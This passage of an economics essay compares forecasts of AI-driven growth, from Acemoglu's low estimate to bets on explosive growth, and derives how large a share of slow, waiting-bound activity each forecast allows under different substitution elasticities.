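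The lowest estimate in the list, by the economist Acemoglu, is a total productivity gain of at most 0.71 percent over ten years. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within the decade. That comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks, which leaves a slow share of more than 95 percent. This share has little to do with waiting, because the calculation doesn't depend on how long a crop takes to grow or a factory takes to build.

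### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, most of the gap between Acemoglu's forecasts and those of the AI companies would close if they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reaches the opposite conclusion. It breaks down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 by source. About 84 percent came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

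The last figure is so small partly because the economists' growth forecasts differ little between scenarios. Their typical forecast for rapid progress is only about one percentage point higher than for the other two. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 percent, and moving from 7 to 20 percent would change a growth forecast by little more than 0.1 percentage points.

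The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI capabilities. One respondent might imagine AI that just meets the description while another imagines something far more capable, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The researchers recognise this problem but think its effect was limited, because respondents' written explanations suggest that most had similar capabilities in mind.

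A second panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, supports the researchers' view. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but their median growth forecast for that scenario was 3 percent, slightly lower than the main survey's. The panels had different members, so the comparison does not prove that anyone changed their view of AI but not of growth. Respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

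### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas expect AI to become extremely capable, so their disagreement with the AI companies is about economics. They suggest thinking first about how rich people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time requires average growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but people's sense of what is plausible comes from living in slowly growing economies, so that sense is weak evidence about an economy with advanced AI.

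They accept that a simple textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. In practice, they think, double-digit growth would require five things:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, even though they also want things that depend on human workers or scarce physical inputs.
3. Customers buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
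4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

Waiting could interfere with several of these. Slow construction would delay both automation and investment, and long experiments would delay new technology. But weak demand or a wave of cyberattacks could keep growth low even if nothing had to wait. So Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent does not show how large they think the gated share is.

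The condition about research may also be stronger than necessary. Binder's rate of about 26 percent a year assumes existing production methods and allows for consumption and construction delays. Reaching that rate would still take fast automation and very high investment.

### What the bets and odds show

Moll has also bet on slower growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession does not count. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Ho.

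At these odds, a bet on fast growth has positive expected winnings if the chance of fast growth is above 20 percent, so someone could reasonably take the bet without thinking fast growth is likely.

The bet is even weaker evidence about the slow share, because output can grow fast for one year while much of the economy is slow. If the slow part grew by 2 percent that year and everything else became unlimited, output could still rise by 15 percent with the slow part making up as much as 89 percent of spending at the start of the year if σ is 0.5, or 70 percent if σ is 0.25.

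In 2023, Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth after widespread automation at 65 percent, and Clancy put them at 10 to 20 percent. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Both were discussing systems far beyond GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and Besiroglu expected automation to be concentrated around the middle of this century. Besiroglu also thought there was about an 80 percent chance that AI would match human abilities this century, which combined with the 65 percent estimate gives roughly even odds of explosive growth.

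With σ at 0.5 and slow activity growing by 2 percent a year, the economy could meet their threshold of 20 percent annual growth for a decade only if the slow share starts below about 20 percent. That is close to the 25 percent of tasks that Besiroglu said the bottleneck argument requires. At a σ of 0.25, however, a slow share of 0.8 percent would prevent explosive growth.

Erdil, Besiroglu's coauthor on explosive growth, was more cautious about timing in a more recent remark. Cunningham quotes Erdil as not expecting US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, even though GATE, which Erdil helped build, can produce that result with reasonable settings. Erdil expects such growth to take longer.

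Some forecasts for the next few years are much closer together. In September 2026, Musk guessed that AI would roughly double US growth to about 4 percent in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Levanon expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Growth of 4 percent in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about whether the economy could grow by 15 or 30 percent a year in the 2030s, or about how much of its output depends on waiting time that cannot be shortened.

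### The largest slow share each forecast allows

The formula for total output can be run backwards to find the largest slow share that is compatible with a forecast. Suppose again that slow activity grows by 2 percent a year and everything else becomes unlimited. Then

largest slow share = (A ÷ Y)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Here A is the output of the slow part and Y is total output at the end of the period, both as multiples of their starting levels. Over 15 years, A is about 1.35. If the economy grows by 15 percent a year, Y is about 8.1, so with an elasticity σ of 0.5, the slow share can be at most 1.35 ÷ 8.1, or 17 percent. The table gives the limits for other growth rates and elasticities.

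| Annual growth for 15 years | Total output, compared with the start | Largest slow share, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.8 times | 42% | 75% | 93% |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 3% | 32% | 75% |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 0.5% | 17% | 64% |
| 30% | 51 times | 0.002% | 3% | 40% |

Anyone who expects growth of 30 percent a year for 15 years has to believe either that very little of the economy is slow or that people can easily replace slow goods with fast ones. Five years of growth at that rate requires much weaker assumptions. If σ is 0.5, it is compatible with a slow share of up to 30 percent.

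The limits also depend on how fast slow activity can grow. If it grew by 10 percent a year, for example because farms and factories ran many slow processes side by side, the limit for 15 percent growth would rise from 17 to 51 percent at a σ of 0.5. If slow activity grew by 2 percent but could also absorb the workers and machines that automation frees elsewhere, the limit would be 41 percent. The second case is a better description of tasks that AI cannot do than of waiting.

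### Why these limits are not beliefs

A forecast of 4 percent growth is compatible with any slow share from zero to the limit in the table. To reach 4 percent at a σ of 0.5, the rest of the economy would have to grow by 4.3 percent a year if the slow share were 10 percent, 6.9 percent if it were 50 percent, and 15.4 percent if it were 70 percent. Someone who expects 4 percent might therefore think that little of the economy is slow but AI will be only modestly useful, or that much of it is slow but AI will transform the rest.

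High forecasts are more informative, but they don't show what forecasters believe about waiting either. A person who predicts 30 percent growth may never have considered which activities have to wait. The table shows only what would have to be true for the prediction to be correct. Growth in a particular year can also be high while most tasks are still slow. Cunningham cites a GATE result in which the world economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated only 40 percent of tasks.

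Regulation can also lower a growth forecast without creating a wait. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund expect AI to raise European productivity by only about 1 percent over five years, in a study that Cunningham includes. They estimate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could remove more than 30 percent of that gain if the rules halved AI's reach in the activities they cover. A rule that only a doctor may make a diagnosis reduces the gain even if a doctor is available immediately.

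Because of how GDP is measured, someone could also forecast low GDP growth while expecting AI to make people much better off. One economist in the Chicago Fed survey pointed out that many uses of ChatGPT do not add to GDP and that cheaper medical diagnoses could even reduce the measured output of health care. Another noted that national accounts do not count new business processes and retraining as assets, so productivity can look low while firms are adapting to AI.

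A survey could ask about waiting more directly. Respondents would forecast growth under rapid AI progress, then forecast it again assuming every building, clinical trial and permit took a tenth of the time. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much they think these delays reduce growth.
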